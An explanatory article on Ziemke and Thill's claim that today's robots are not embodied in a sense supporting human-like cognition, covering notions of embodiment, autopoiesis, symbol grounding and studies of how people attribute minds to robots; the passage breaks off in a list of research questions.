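# "Robots are not Embodied!": Ziemke and Thill on Robot Bodies and Social Human-Robot Interaction

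## What did Ziemke and Thill claim, and in which sense of "embodied"?

In *Robots are not Embodied!* (2014), a five-page conference paper, the cognitive scientists Tom Ziemke and Serge Thill argue that today's robots are not embodied in a sense that could support anything close to human embodied cognition and intentionality. They also argue that this matters for how people and robots interact. The paper is part of a long discussion of embodied cognition, the view that thinking depends on the body and its interaction with the world, not just on computation in the brain. Many researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) took that view as a reason to build robots instead of only writing programs, because a robot has a body and so seemed to meet the condition.

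According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Embodied Cognition*, traditional cognitive science studied thought apart from the body's means of sensing and moving, while embodied cognitive science treats perceiving, thinking and moving as dependent on the physical body. Intentionality is the property of mental states of being about something. Beliefs about the weather, fears of dogs and intentions to act all have it. Thellman, Silvervarg and Ziemke (2017), in *Folk-Psychological Interpretation of Human vs. Humanoid Robot Behavior*, take their account of intentionality from the philosopher John Searle, who counts beliefs, desires and perceptions among the states that have it.

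Ziemke and Thill claim that "today's robots", meaning those of 2014, are not embodied in any sense that would make near-human cognition and intentionality possible. This claim is narrower than the paper's title. It leaves open what other machines might achieve, and it allows that today's robots may be embodied in other senses. Pointing to a robot's arms and cameras therefore refutes the title but not the claim.

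The conference, the first in what its organisers called "robo-philosophy", took place at Aarhus University in Denmark from 20 to 23 August 2014. The organisers, Johanna Seibt, Raul Hakli and Marco Nørskov, also edited the proceedings, *Sociable Robots and the Future of Social Relations*, where the paper is on pages 49 to 53. The publisher, IOS Press, makes only the abstract free to read, but Ziemke had set out the distinctions behind the paper in several earlier papers that are free in full.

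Ziemke and Thill write in their abstract that cognitive scientists increasingly accept that human cognition is embodied but disagree about what that means. Most agree that sensing and moving are fundamental, partly because AI researchers shifted from computer programs to robots as models of the mind. Yet Ziemke and Thill argue that most embodied AI reduces the body to an interface between the world and internal processes that remain as computational as they were decades ago. They call this robotic functionalism, a term from the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad for the view that a mind is a functional organisation that includes sensing and acting as well as computation. They find the same picture of the body in much of cognitive science and the philosophy of mind.

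The conference programme, Aarhus University's *Robophilosophy* (2014), contains an earlier version of the abstract and lists the talk under Ziemke alone, with the title "Robots are not embodied: Implications for human-robot social interaction". The two abstracts match almost word for word until the last sentence. In the talk version, Ziemke denies that robots have any embodiment that would permit "human-like embodied cognition". The printed version has "anything even close to human embodied cognition and intentionality". That is arguably a stronger denial, since it also rules out approximations and adds intentionality to what robots lack. A reader could accept that a robot's cognition is unlike a human's and still hold that its internal states are about the objects around it. The printed claim rules out that position if those states are supposed to have anything close to human intentionality.

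Both abstracts end with the claim that this lack has implications for social interaction, but neither names any. Social human-robot interaction (social HRI) is the study of interaction in which people treat a robot as a social partner. Ziemke and Thill's abstract discusses what robots lack, but not what people attribute to them. *The Intentional Stance Test-2* defines anthropomorphism as the attribution of human characteristics to non-humans, which includes even seeing a face in a cloud. The intentional stance is narrower. The philosopher Daniel Dennett coined the term for predicting a system's behaviour by ascribing beliefs and desires to it and assuming that it acts rationally on them. Someone who takes the stance need not believe that the system has a mind. As Thellman and colleagues point out, a viewer can follow Donald Duck's anger at the chipmunks stealing his pancakes without supposing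 that Donald exists.

### Six notions of embodiment

The paper's title is false in the ordinary robotics sense of "embodied". The survey *Embodiment in Socially Interactive Robots* (2019) describes embodiment as "a defining feature of robotics". *Social Robots and Society* reports that when researchers define robots at all, they usually mean embodied machines that sense their surroundings and respond through actuators such as motors. The title's claim makes sense only if "embodied" has other meanings, which Ziemke had set out in two earlier papers. *Are Robots Embodied?*, a 2001 workshop paper, distinguished five notions of the kind of body that embodied cognition might require. *What's that Thing Called Embodiment?* (2003) revised the list and added a sixth.

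The broadest notion is structural coupling, a term from the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela. A system is structurally coupled to its environment when each can disturb the state of the other. In *On Bots and Bacteria* (1999), Quick, Dautenhahn and colleagues turned this into an exact definition of embodiment. A system is embodied in an environment if, at every moment when both exist, some of the environment's possible states can perturb the system and some of the system's possible states can perturb the environment. Neither has to be material. Quick and colleagues were developing a program, Phenomorph, that moves between web pages much as the bacterium *E. coli* moves through a liquid. The bacterium swims smoothly when it meets nutrients and otherwise tumbles in random directions. Phenomorph follows hyperlinks in a "running" or a "tumbling" manner, with keywords chosen by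 the user serving as the nutrients. By their definition, the program is embodied in the web.

But this definition makes almost everything else embodied too. Ziemke gives the example, which he credits to Quick and Dautenhahn themselves, of a granite outcrop on the Antarctic tundra. Wind wears at the rock and the rock alters the flow of air, so the rock is embodied, although few cognitive scientists would look to it for an example of embodied cognition. Quick and colleagues partly answer this by treating embodiment as a matter of degree, which one might measure by the complexity of the exchange between system and environment. They also concede that meeting the definition does not guarantee any interesting interaction. A rock would presumably score very low, but the scale does not fix the point at which cognition begins, and Ziemke and Thill's claim depends on that point.

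Historical embodiment adds the condition that a system's present fit with its environment results from their past interactions. An animal's body qualifies because the organism and its surroundings have adjusted to each other over a long time. The system again need not be physical. Ziemke cites the theorist Alexander Riegler, who allows that a computer program may become embodied if it arises by self-organisation rather than explicit design.

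Physical embodiment means having a material body. This excludes software but again includes the granite outcrop and, as Ziemke observes, chairs and tables. Roboticists generally mean something stricter. Rodney Brooks, a pioneer of behaviour-based robotics, held that an intelligent system needs representations grounded in the physical world, so its builder must connect it to that world through sensors and actuators. Ziemke considered listing this as a separate notion, "sensorimotor embodiment", but decided against it because he found it hard to say what distinguishes a sensor or a motor from any other channel of disturbance. His list therefore includes what most roboticists mean by the word only as a variant of physical embodiment.

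Organismoid embodiment requires a body that resembles a living one, if only slightly, in form or in its capacities for sensing and moving. Ziemke's simplest example is a Khepera, a small wheeled robot, which Henrik Lund, Barbara Webb and John Hallam used to model how crickets find their way to a calling song. They gave it two microphones as far apart as a cricket's ears, though its body was otherwise very different from a cricket's. In both cricket and robot, that spacing reduces the internal processing needed to respond selectively to certain sound frequencies. Cog, a humanoid robot from Brooks's group, is at the complex end of the range. One motive for building such machines is George Lakoff and Mark Johnson's theory that people understand abstract concepts through bodily metaphors. If people understand what it means to grasp an idea by drawing on their experience of grasping objects, a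 robot without a hand can hardly be expected to understand it.

Only living bodies have organismic embodiment. Living systems are autopoietic, meaning that they continually produce their own components. A bacterium does this, whereas other processes make a car's parts. On this view, which comes from theoretical biology, cognition occurs only in autopoietic systems.

The sixth notion, social embodiment, comes from the psychologist Lawrence Barsalou and colleagues. Postures, arm movements and facial expressions arise during social interaction and help people process social information. For instance, people tend to mimic the bodily states they perceive in others, and bodily states in turn produce feelings. Ziemke calls this notion partly "orthogonal" to the other five because it concerns what bodies do in social life rather than which kind of body a given kind of cognition requires.

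Those other five senses become roughly more restrictive from first to last, but only four of them form a nested sequence. Everything with organismic embodiment also has organismoid embodiment, everything organismoid is physical, and everything physical is structurally coupled to its surroundings. Historical embodiment is also a special case of structural coupling, and every living body has it, but it overlaps with physical embodiment without either including the other. A self-organised program can be historically embodied without being physical, and a chair is physical but not historically embodied, because it hasn't adapted to anything.

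### A humanoid robot on the list

A humanoid robot that stands in a lobby, turns its head towards whoever speaks, and waves is embodied in three senses. It is structurally coupled to the lobby, since voices change its internal state and its movements change its surroundings. It has physical embodiment, including the stricter kind that requires sensors and motors. It also has more organismoid embodiment than the cricket robot, which shared only one measurement with the insect it was modelled on.

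It is less clear whether the robot is historically embodied. Ziemke notes that humans usually design robots of this kind, and a robot whose behaviours were all fixed at the factory would not qualify. One that had learned in the lobby to pick out a voice from the noise might qualify under Riegler's definition, which requires only that a system has gained competence in the environment where it developed. The robot is clearly not organismically embodied, because it does not produce its own motors or casing. In 2001, Ziemke held that only biological systems were embodied in this way, given the technology of the time.

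When a visitor waves back at a robot, the visitor shows the kind of social embodiment effect Barsalou describes. This does not establish whether the robot's own raised arm plays a comparable part in its processing. In 2003, Ziemke left to future research the question of whether social embodiment needs a living body.

So "robots are not embodied" is false of this machine in at least three senses, true in one, and open to argument in the others. The 2014 qualifier is meant to pick out the senses that count, but it doesn't match any single sense on the list. Organismic embodiment is the obvious candidate, but it applies to every living thing, which Ziemke called "not particularly restrictive at all". He added that tying cognition to life to some degree avoids the question of what makes human cognition special. Bacteria are embodied in this sense, yet they have nothing close to a human mind.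 A living body is therefore at most one of several requirements for near-human cognition. That is enough for the claim about robots, because if near-human cognition requires a living body, a machine without one can't have it, however human its shape.

Opponents can accept every judgment about the robot in the lobby and still reject the conclusion. Ziemke (2023), in *Understanding Social Robots*, describes a common view that robots escape the old philosophical objections to computer minds, such as the lack of intentionality, because they have a physical and sensorimotor connection to the world. People who hold this view think the kinds of embodiment the robot already has are the ones that matter.

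### From a question to an assertion

Ziemke's 2001 paper had a question as its title and mostly sorted the possible answers. He wrote that he lacked the space to argue for or against any of the notions of embodiment in much detail. But he gave far more room to organismic embodiment, which he said derived from his earlier work with the roboticist Noel Sharkey, and he concluded that robots built with current technology could serve as models of embodied cognition but could not be embodied cognizers themselves. The core of the 2014 claim and its restriction to present technology therefore date back to at least 2001. In 2003 he made the restriction more explicit, adding that artificial autopoietic systems might one day exist, perhaps made from self-repairing materials.

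Ziemke came closer to taking sides in *Embodied AI as Science*, which he wrote after a workshop on embodied AI. He contrasted robotic functionalism with a radical view on which all cognition depends on the body, and argued for neither, though he called it "hardly a secret" that he favoured the radical view. He complained that researchers conflated the two. At the workshop, one speaker argued that even mathematics is embodied, because it builds on bodily experience. In the discussion that followed, another participant said that an air traffic controller's work is not embodied, presumably because the controller hardly moves. Although these positions are opposites, nobody present objected until long afterwards.

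Ziemke's 2001 paper asked "Are Robots Embodied?", and in 2014 he and Thill answered that they are not. The larger change was their claim that what robots lack as bodies has consequences for the people who interact with them. In 2001 Ziemke had listed the role of embodiment in social interaction among the things his paper did not address. In 2003 he added social embodiment to his list of notions of embodiment, but left its relation to the others largely unexplored.

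## Why would a body with sensors and motors not be enough?

Giving a computer a body once seemed to answer a well-known objection to thinking machines. In 1980 John Searle imagined a person who knows no Chinese locked in a room. Someone passes Chinese writing under the door, and the person follows English instructions to work out which Chinese characters to pass back. If the instructions are good enough, Chinese speakers outside will think they are getting sensible answers to their questions, yet the person inside understands none of the Chinese. Searle's target was "strong AI", the view that a computer with the right program literally has a mind. The person in the Chinese Room does everything that such a computer does, so Searle concluded that the computer understands no more than the person and lacks intentionality.

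Stevan Harnad drew a narrower lesson in 1990. He compared the symbols in a computer to the words in a book, which have meaning only because readers supply it. He asked how symbols could have meaning for the system that uses them, and called this the symbol grounding problem. Hooijmans and Keijzer (2007), in *Robotics, Biological Grounding and the Fregean Tradition*, point out that Searle blamed symbol manipulation itself, whereas Harnad blamed its lack of connection to the world. Harnad proposed giving the system sensors that would feed neural networks that recognise patterns. The symbol for "horse" would then depend on contact with horses as well as on its relations to other symbols. A robot with cameras and motors seemed to fit his proposal.

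Searle had already rejected this kind of proposal, which he called the "robot reply". Suppose some of the characters entering the room come from a robot's camera, and some of those leaving it move the robot's arms. The person inside still only matches characters with other characters, and need not know there is a robot. In Ziemke's 2001 account, Searle held that the computer doesn't understand because its symbols have no causal connections to the world. A robot does have such connections, but Searle also thought a machine would need some of the causal powers of living brains, which a camera does not obviously provide.

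### The argument step by step

Ziemke and Thill state a diagnosis and a conclusion in their 2014 abstract, and write that there are "good reasons" for the conclusion. Ziemke had given such reasons in *Are Robots Embodied?* and in *Enactive artificial intelligence* (2009), which he wrote with the cognitive scientist Tom Froese. Together, these papers yield the following argument:

1. Computation alone does not give a system intentionality. This is Searle's conclusion, which Ziemke accepted in 2001.
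2. Most embodied AI uses the body as an interface between the world and internal processes that are as computational as before. Ziemke and Thill write this in the 2014 abstract.
3. Such an interface does not supply the missing intentionality, because the system's symbols and goals still have meaning only for its designers and observers. Ziemke argued this in 2001, and again with Froese in 2009.
4. Things can have meaning for a system only if the system produces and maintains itself. Froese and Ziemke defend this in 2009, and Ziemke's 2001 paper relies on something close to it.
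5. Today's robots do not produce and maintain themselves. This comes from the 2001 paper.
6. Today's robots are therefore not embodied in any sense that would allow for anything close to human embodied cognition and intentionality. This is the conclusion of the 2014 abstract.

The conclusion follows from premises 4 and 5 alone. Premises 1 to 3 support premise 4 by ruling out its main rival, the view that computation plus sensors and motors is enough. But ruling out that view doesn't show that self-production is what robots lack, so premise 4 needs its own argument.

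Premise 2 partly describes a research field, and Ziemke gave an example in *Embodied AI as Science*. A group at the University of Toronto ran traditional symbolic AI on physical robots, continuing an approach that began in the 1960s with Shakey, a robot built at Stanford. Few researchers in embodied AI would have counted this as embodied AI. Attaching wheels and a camera to a symbol system evidently does not change how it works inside. Stapleton (2016), in *Leaky Levels and the Case for Proper Embodiment*, describes the underlying view, in which the body senses and acts but otherwise just keeps the brain alive.

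Not every robot fits this description. Rodney Brooks built robots that kept no detailed internal model of their surroundings and relied on the world as "its own best model". Varela and his co-authors cited Brooks's work in 1991 as an example of the AI they wanted. The word "most" in premise 2 allows for such exceptions, but the conclusion covers all of today's robots. For machines like Brooks's, the argument therefore depends on the later premises, which concern where a robot's goals come from rather than whether it manipulates symbols.

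### Watches, newts and cells

Ziemke's account of what robots lack begins with the biologist Jakob von Uexküll (1864–1944), who compared the making of a watch with the growth of a newt. A watchmaker first makes the hands, springs and cogs and then fits them together around a centre, which von Uexküll called a centripetal process. A newt starts as a single cell and forms its organs from there, which he called centrifugal. In Ziemke's summary of von Uexküll, machines act according to plans, while organisms are "acting plans". Von Uexküll held that a machine cannot repair itself because it follows rules that people have built into it and that only people can change. An organism contains its own rule and the living material needed to carry out repairs.

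Maturana and Varela later made this contrast more exact. In an autopoietic system, the components must continually regenerate the network of processes that produces them, and they must also make the system a distinct unit in its surroundings. A living cell meets both conditions because its metabolism builds the membrane, and the membrane keeps the chemicals of the metabolism from drifting apart. Maturana and Varela call machines such as robots allopoietic, because their operation produces something other than themselves.

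The distinction matters for intentionality because an organism has a standard of success that does not depend on anyone's opinion. If it deals with its surroundings badly enough, it dies. Ziemke argued that a robot has no such standard. Engineers judge its behaviour by a fitness function, a reward or an error measure that they choose themselves.

Froese and Ziemke take a similar idea from the philosopher Hans Jonas, who discussed a torpedo that steers towards its target. The torpedo senses and moves, and an observer can describe it as pursuing a goal, but it still exists when it is switched off. An organism has to stay active to exist, and Jonas thought that this gives it a concern with its own continuation. In his view, sensing and moving amount to purposeful action only when such a concern connects them.

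Froese and Ziemke turn this into two requirements for artificial systems. They work within the enactive approach, which Di Paolo and Thompson (*The Enactive Approach*, 2012) describe as the view that cognition depends on the living body as an autonomous system. The first requirement is constitutive autonomy, which means that a system must generate its own identity. Autopoiesis is the biochemical form of this. The second is adaptivity. Any self-maintaining system can survive only a limited range of states, and an adaptive system can detect that it is drifting towards the edge of that range and act to turn back. Without adaptivity, every state short of destruction would be equally good for the system. Froese and Ziemke argue that both properties are necessary for sense-making, in which events acquire meaning in relation to a system's needs, but they don't claim that the two are sufficient.

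Meeting the first requirement would be very hard. Engineers normally specify a machine's parts and their arrangement, so the machine's identity comes from outside it. Artificial evolution has the same drawback, because a designer has to specify roughly what kind of thing will evolve. Froese and Ziemke conclude that engineers would instead have to design an environment in which an agent forms itself. They call this "the hard problem of enactive AI".

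Ziemke continued this theme after 2014. The subtitle of *The body of knowledge* (2016) refers to "the role of the living body in grounding embodied cognition", so the living body now has the grounding role that Harnad had given to sensors. *The Circularity of the Embodied Mind* (2020) describes one way this could work. It distinguishes the cycles by which an organism regulates itself from the cycles of sensing and moving that connect it to its environment, and it treats sensing and moving as rooted in self-regulation. If the living body only received sensory input and produced motor output, nothing would distinguish it from a robot's body.

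### A lawn mower and a hedgehog

When a robot lawn mower's battery runs low, it stops cutting, finds its way back to the charging station and docks. On the same lawn, a hungry hedgehog is looking for beetles. Both have an internal energy level that falls over time and changes what they do. Both sense their surroundings, and their movements affect what they sense next. Both can fail, and a neighbour watching them might well call both hungry.

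The mower may even be adaptive in a loose sense. A well-designed one could compare its remaining charge with its distance from the station and turn back early when far away. Froese and Ziemke accept that researchers can study adaptivity in systems like this, where a designer has imposed the limits.

On Ziemke and Thill's account, the mower and the hedgehog differ in what happens when they run out of energy. If the mower runs flat behind a hedge, it is still the same mower, and its owner can charge it next week, but a hedgehog that starves ceases to exist as a living system. The beetles a hedgehog eats also become part of its tissues, including those it uses to find beetles, whereas charging the mower does not replace a worn blade.

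The mower's goal also depends on its manufacturer. An update could make it return at half charge, or never, and neither setting would be worse for the mower. Froese and Ziemke make this point with a robot imagined by Paul Bourgine and John Stewart, which moves around on a table and has to avoid standing still or falling off. Bourgine and Stewart counted it as cognitive, although it is not autopoietic. Froese and Ziemke reply that an experimenter could just as well add a rule that the robot must stay on the left half of the table. The robot would then stop being cognitive as soon as it crossed the middle, although this would make no difference to the robot.

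### What the functionalist can say

A functionalist, who holds that a system's organisation makes it a mind, can accept everything about the hedgehog and still reject premise 3. Suppose the mower stores a map on which the charger is next to the shed. If someone moves the charger, the mower will go to the wrong place. Its internal state seems to be about the charger, and to be mistaken, whether or not anyone interprets it. The mower has nothing at stake, but it isn't obvious that a system needs something at stake for its internal states to be about anything.

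Froese and Ziemke would answer that the map is mistaken only relative to a purpose that the designers gave the mower. They say much the same about a robot described by Domenico Parisi, which had two extra inputs representing hunger and thirst. The inputs affect what the robot does, but in their view "hunger" is an observer's metaphor. The functionalist can respond that the hedgehog did not choose its purposes either, because natural selection gave it them. But Froese and Ziemke base meaning on what the organism does now to keep itself alive, not on its evolutionary history. That explains why beetles matter to the hedgehog, but it explains much less well why a machine to which nothing matters could not have a state that is about a charger. The dispute is partly over whether "meaning" refers to being about something or to mattering to someone.

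Functionalists have also long objected that Searle overlooked multiple realisability, the possibility that the same mental state could occur in very different materials. The objection has less force against Froese and Ziemke, whose first requirement is for a kind of organisation in any material. They leave open whether metabolism is the only way to meet it, and they consider it unsettled whether a computer model of a self-producing system could itself be one. They therefore disagree with functionalists largely about which organisation matters.

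A more general problem with premise 4 is that "not alive" does not logically imply "no intentionality". As Froese and Ziemke reconstruct it, von Uexküll's reasoning starts from people's experience of their own meaningful world. People also experience other animals as agents, so it is reasonable to suppose that animals have meaningful worlds too. This gives no reason to exclude machines. Froese and Ziemke concede in a footnote that their claim about metabolism doesn't follow "from some logical necessity of the argument", and they ask readers to judge it by the coherence it brings to the theory. That is a reasonable defence of a research programme, but a flat denial about robots needs stronger support.

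In *Could All Life Be Sentient?* (2025), Evan Thompson, one of the founders of the enactive approach, discusses the idea that all organisms are sentient, meaning capable of feeling. He sets aside the stronger claim that only organisms are sentient, because assessing it would require a separate examination of artificial systems. Ziemke and Thill's conclusion depends on a similarly strong claim about intentionality, that only organisms have it. That claim would not follow even if every living thing had a mind, because some non-living things might have one too.

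Hooijmans and Keijzer put the worry more modestly. Their "biological grounding problem" is that researchers cannot be sure the robots they build are agents at all, because people readily see agency in anything that resembles an animal. A six-legged robot looks like an insect, but the resemblance may be superficial. Hooijmans and Keijzer ask for criteria that would settle whether robots are agents, without concluding that they aren't. Premise 4 is one proposed criterion.

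### Robots that learn, evolve or need protection

Machines have changed a great deal since von Uexküll compared them to watches, so Premise 5 may seem out of date. Ziemke acknowledged in 2001 that robots could already learn and that Hod Lipson and Jordan Pollack had used artificial evolution to design robot bodies. But those bodies evolved inside a computer, and once people had built them, the individual robots did not grow or adapt their bodies any further. Ziemke wrote that such self-organisation "starts and ends with a bunch of physical parts and a computer program". A designer also started the process and decided what counted as success.

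This reply works well against learning and evolution, which can change a robot's behaviour or shape without making it responsible for its own existence. Regulation of an internal variable is harder to dismiss, because a robot might keep its temperature or charge within bounds as an animal does. Froese and Ziemke answer that ordinary regulation protects only the chosen variable, not the mechanism that regulates it. A thermostat keeps a room warm but does nothing to maintain itself. An autopoietic system keeps its own organisation constant, including the mechanisms that do the regulating.

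*Mind the matter*, an article on soft robotics, discusses Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio's proposal to make robots deliberately vulnerable by building them from soft, fragile materials. The robots would face real risks because their bodies would have to stay within a narrow range of states to remain viable. Such a machine would be closer to Jonas's organism than the lawn mower is, because its behaviour would help preserve the body that makes the behaviour possible. But it still would not produce its own parts. Whether it meets premise 4 depends on whether meaning requires a system to produce itself or only to protect itself from destruction, and Jonas's remarks about concern fit both readings fairly well.

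### Are robots run by large learned models still "today's robots"?

Many robots built since Ziemke and Thill's paper use vision-language-action models, large neural networks that turn camera images and verbal instructions into movements. Others use world models, which predict what will happen after an action. *ISEED* (2026), which presents a control architecture for humanoid robots, credits such systems with stronger grounding in sensing and movement and better predictions of the results of actions. These networks are much closer to what Harnad proposed than a program of hand-written symbolic rules is. A functionalist who thinks this kind of grounding is enough has a better case now than in 2014.

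But *ISEED* also contains evidence that Premise 2 still describes such robots quite well. Much of what these models learn is stored in parameters that engineers intend to reuse in different robot bodies. This partly separates the knowledge from the body and surroundings in which the robot acquired it, whereas an animal's knowledge develops together with its particular body. The robots' processing is now learned instead of following hand-written rules, but it is still computation, and the body is, if anything, easier to exchange. A functionalist could draw the opposite lesson from the reuse of parameters, since a skill that still works in a different body apparently did not depend very much on the first one.

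Premise 5 is largely unaffected. Like Shakey, a robot that folds laundry with a large learned model does not produce its own motors, and people supply its training rewards or example movements. If premise 4 is true, the conclusion still holds for these robots. But if sensorimotor grounding is enough for intentionality, they are more likely to have it than any earlier robots.

### Sentience and living bodies

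The journal *Animal Sentience* has recently published a similar dispute. Birch (2025), in *Précis of The Edge of Sentience*, argues that people often have to make decisions without knowing whether an animal, a patient or an AI system is sentient. He proposes asking whether the system is a "sentience candidate", for which it would be negligent not to consider precautions. Amanda Sharkey, a retired computer scientist at the University of Sheffield, objects in her 2026 commentary *Artificial Sentience* that sentience occurs in living bodies, not in artificial systems, including robots. She warns that leaving the question open could lead people to waste effort protecting machines that cannot suffer, and to trust these machines too much. Marino, in *AI is not the kind of thing that can ever be sentient*, uses wording even closer to Ziemke and Thill's title, writing that "AI (even robots) are not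 embodied".

These commentaries are about feeling, which is different from intentionality. A belief about tomorrow's weather is about something but need not feel like anything. So someone could accept Sharkey's view and still hold that a robot's map is about its surroundings. Sharkey and Marino also go further than Ziemke and Thill, who limited their claim to the robots of their time, and Marino's title rules out sentient AI permanently.

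Hansen and Olesen, in another 2026 commentary on Birch, take a position between his neutrality and Sharkey's denial, though they are not replying to her. They note that researchers identified the markers of sentience in living systems, where some of those markers help the system maintain itself. If engineers reproduce such a marker in a machine that does not maintain itself, it may be less reliable as evidence. Suppose a lawn mower held a damaged wheel off the ground, as an injured animal protects a leg. For Sharkey, this could not be a sign of pain, because the mower isn't alive. Hansen and Olesen's argument supports only the weaker conclusion that the behaviour would be weaker evidence of pain in the mower than in the animal.

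## What do people attribute to robots, and do they mean it?

Ziemke and Thill's claim about social interaction depends partly on how people see robots, because a social robot's lack of intentionality would hardly matter to people if they treated it like any other appliance. Three years after the conference paper, Thellman and colleagues tested how similarly people judge a robot's behaviour and a person's.

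### Ellis in the kitchen

They gave a questionnaire to 93 university students and kept the answers of 90. Of these, 47 saw pictures of a woman called Ellis in a kitchen, and 43 saw a humanoid robot called Ellis doing the same things. A caption under each picture described the behaviour. Ellis mopped the floor, lied about having cooked the dinner, made a fantastic cake, burned the cake, got a tip from the dinner guests, broke a glass, was happy to be in the kitchen, and was frustrated over cooking.

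The students rated on a seven-point scale how intentional and how desirable each behaviour was, and how far Ellis controlled it. The averages for the two versions of Ellis were close:

| Average rating | Person | Robot |
|---|---|---|
| Intentional | 4.14 | 4.16 |
| Under Ellis's control | 4.61 | 4.08 |
| Desirable | 3.82 | 4.17 |

Only the difference in control was statistically significant, and it was small, about a quarter of a standard deviation. It was much larger for two of the behaviours, lying and being happy, over which the students thought the robot had considerably less control. Thellman and colleagues had no explanation for this. They noticed that the robot's clumsy-looking fingers apparently did not lead students to think it had less control over breaking the glass.

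The average intentionality ratings were nearly equal overall, but they combine two opposite differences. Students found the desirable behaviours slightly more intentional in the person (5.40 against 5.00), but found burning the cake, breaking the glass and being frustrated more intentional in the robot. (One sentence in the paper's results section states the opposite about these three, but the averages fit its discussion section.) Thellman and colleagues suggest that people may see robots as more malevolent than humans. That seems a strong reading, because students thought it fairly implausible that either version of Ellis had broken the glass in pursuit of a conscious goal (the average was 2.5 for the robot and 1.6 for the person). Perhaps they found it easier to imagine a person having an accident than a robot.

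The students rated the plausibility of seven kinds of cause: conscious goals, actions, outcomes, uncontrollable events, temporary states, dispositions, and features of someone or something in Ellis's surroundings. In roughly four out of five comparisons, the ratings for the person and the robot did not differ significantly. (Thellman and colleagues count 46 out of 58, although seven causes for eight behaviours make 56.) Nine of the twelve differences they report concerned goals or dispositions. Students found a goal more plausible as a cause of the person's fantastic cake than of the robot's, but less plausible as a cause of the person's burnt cake, broken glass and frustration than of the robot's. They found dispositions more plausible for the person in five of the eight cases. The Swedish word for "disposition" in the questionnaire also means "personality trait", so students may have been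 reluctant to attribute a personality to a robot, rather than a stable tendency to behave in some way.

The students' agreement score for intentionality was also almost as high for the robot (0.97) as for the person (0.99), where 1 is perfect. Thellman and colleagues infer that participants were highly confident in their interpretations, but people can agree on an answer without being confident about it. The score also measures the reliability of the whole group's average, which can be high in a group of more than 40 even if individuals differ quite a lot. For two individual students judging the robot, it is only between 0.4 and 0.5.

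A larger problem is that a single still picture shows very little behaviour, so the students had to rely on the captions, some of which already described the robot in mental terms. Lying requires an intention to deceive, so a student who accepted that the robot "lies about having cooked the dinner" had accepted an intention before reaching the first question. The study shows that people can apply ordinary psychological explanations to a robot when someone describes it in those terms. It is weaker evidence that they would do so unprompted while watching a robot move around a real kitchen. Thellman and colleagues call their method "relatively simple" and planned to move on to picture sequences, films and live encounters.

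### What a physical body changes

*Embodiment in Socially Interactive Robots*, by Eric Deng, Bilge Mutlu and Maja Matarić, reviews 65 experiments from 2003 to 2017 that compared a physical robot with a virtual or otherwise less embodied agent. In 63% of them, the results purely favoured the physical robot, and in about 6% they were mostly or entirely against it. The rest were neutral or mixed but mainly positive. Of the 57 experiments that measured how people perceived the agent, 43 favoured the physical robot. For task performance, 37 results favoured the physical robot, 12 were neutral and 3 were against it. In one experiment, people complied with odd requests, such as throwing books into the bin, more often when the request came from a robot in the room than when it came from a virtual agent.

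These counts show the direction of the effects but not their size. Twenty-four of the experiments were also small, with fewer than 30 participants. People's ratings did not always match their behaviour. In one experiment, participants chose to interact with a robot more than with its virtual version, but did not rate it correspondingly higher.

More recent comparisons are less consistent. A 2026 meta-analysis, *Meta-Analyzing the Impacts of Social Robots on Children's Social and Emotional Development*, found an average benefit of 0.33 standard deviations for physical robots and 0.23 for virtual ones. The difference was not significant, but only eight of the results concerned virtual robots, so the analysis could easily have missed a real difference. *Responsible Personalisation* (2026) cites a study in which children felt more empathy for a physical robot than for the same robot on a screen,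 and others that found no difference in trust. *Exploring child engagement in a multi-robot tutor-peer learning scenario* (Raggioli, Maharjan and colleagues, 2026) reports that several studies of teaching found no clear advantage for robot tutors over screens or tablets, although another found that learners remembered more words with a physical robot.

A physical body can also make people respond less favourably to a robot. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of psychological and behavioural responses* compared artificial agents with human partners and found that people thought the agents less competent, especially when the agents were physical rather than virtual. *A Procedure for Classifying Attachments and Affective Social Bonds in Human-Robot Dyads* (2026) cites evidence that a physical body increased the sense of being with a social partner when people could touch the robot, but had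 no effect or a negative one when touch was restricted. It also notes that people describe agents without bodies as friends, and grieve when companies withdraw them. A physical body often strengthens social responses, but people also respond socially to agents without one.

### Four opponents in a brain scanner

In *Can Machines Think?*, Krach, Hegel and colleagues (2008) looked for a response that participants would not have to put into words. Twenty young men played a version of the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each decide whether to cooperate or compete. They believed they were playing against four different opponents: a laptop, a pair of Lego arms that pressed buttons, a child-sized humanoid robot called BARTHOC Jr., and a man. In fact, all four made random moves.

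The participants' choices and reaction times did not differ significantly between opponents, and they competed in about 60% of rounds overall. But activity in two brain regions associated with thinking about other minds, the right temporo-parietal junction and the medial frontal cortex, increased steadily from the laptop to the Lego arms to BARTHOC Jr. to the man. The participants also reported having more fun with the more human-like opponents and attributed more intelligence to them. Some insulted BARTHOC Jr. during the briefing or waved to it afterwards, and nobody did this with the laptop or the Lego arms.

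The robots' bodies were not in view during the scan. The participants had sat opposite all four opponents beforehand, but in the scanner they saw a picture of the current opponent for two seconds and then only the scores. Their memories or beliefs about an opponent were evidently enough to change their brain activity. It is less certain that this activity amounted to attributing a mind. As Krach and colleagues note, the temporo-parietal junction also helps people distinguish their own actions from those of others, and the participants may have been imagining the button presses they had watched earlier.

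A later experiment, described in Datteri's *The Attribution of Rationality to Robots* (2026), gave a different result. In 2012, Chaminade and colleagues had people play rock, paper, scissors against a human, a small humanoid robot and a random number generator, and the same two regions responded only to the human. Thellman and colleagues point out that this game was very simple, but so was the one Krach and colleagues used. Brain imaging has therefore not settled whether people think about a robot's mind the way they think about a person's.

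None of these findings conflicts with Ziemke and Thill's claim, because the experiments use "embodiment" in the physical sense. Deng, Mutlu and Matarić list all six of Ziemke's notions of embodiment, including the organismic one, but use a combination of social embodiment and structural coupling for their own review. Neither a robot nor its animated version is alive, so a living body cannot explain why people respond to them differently. In the study by Krach and colleagues, one opponent did have a living body, and he produced the strongest response. But he also looked the most human, and participants had good reason to think he was really making decisions, so the experiment cannot separate these explanations. In any case, people's responses to a robot are evidence about people, and the robot could lack intentionality however strongly they respond.

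### Attributing a mind and believing in one

Thellman and colleagues warn against reading their results as evidence that people believe in robot minds. They make this point with a comparison to Donald Duck, citing Ziemke and Thill's 2014 paper. A student could have rated the robot's behavior with the cake as intentional, as someone following a cartoon might, while doubting that the robot had any interest in cake. The questionnaire could not distinguish such a rating from one based on a belief that the robot had a mind.

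Thellman and Ziemke (2019), in *The Intentional Stance Toward Robots*, argue that researchers often confuse four questions:

- Do robots have minds?
- Do people think that robots have minds?
- Which mental states do people ascribe to robots?
- Does ascribing mental states help people to predict what robots will do?

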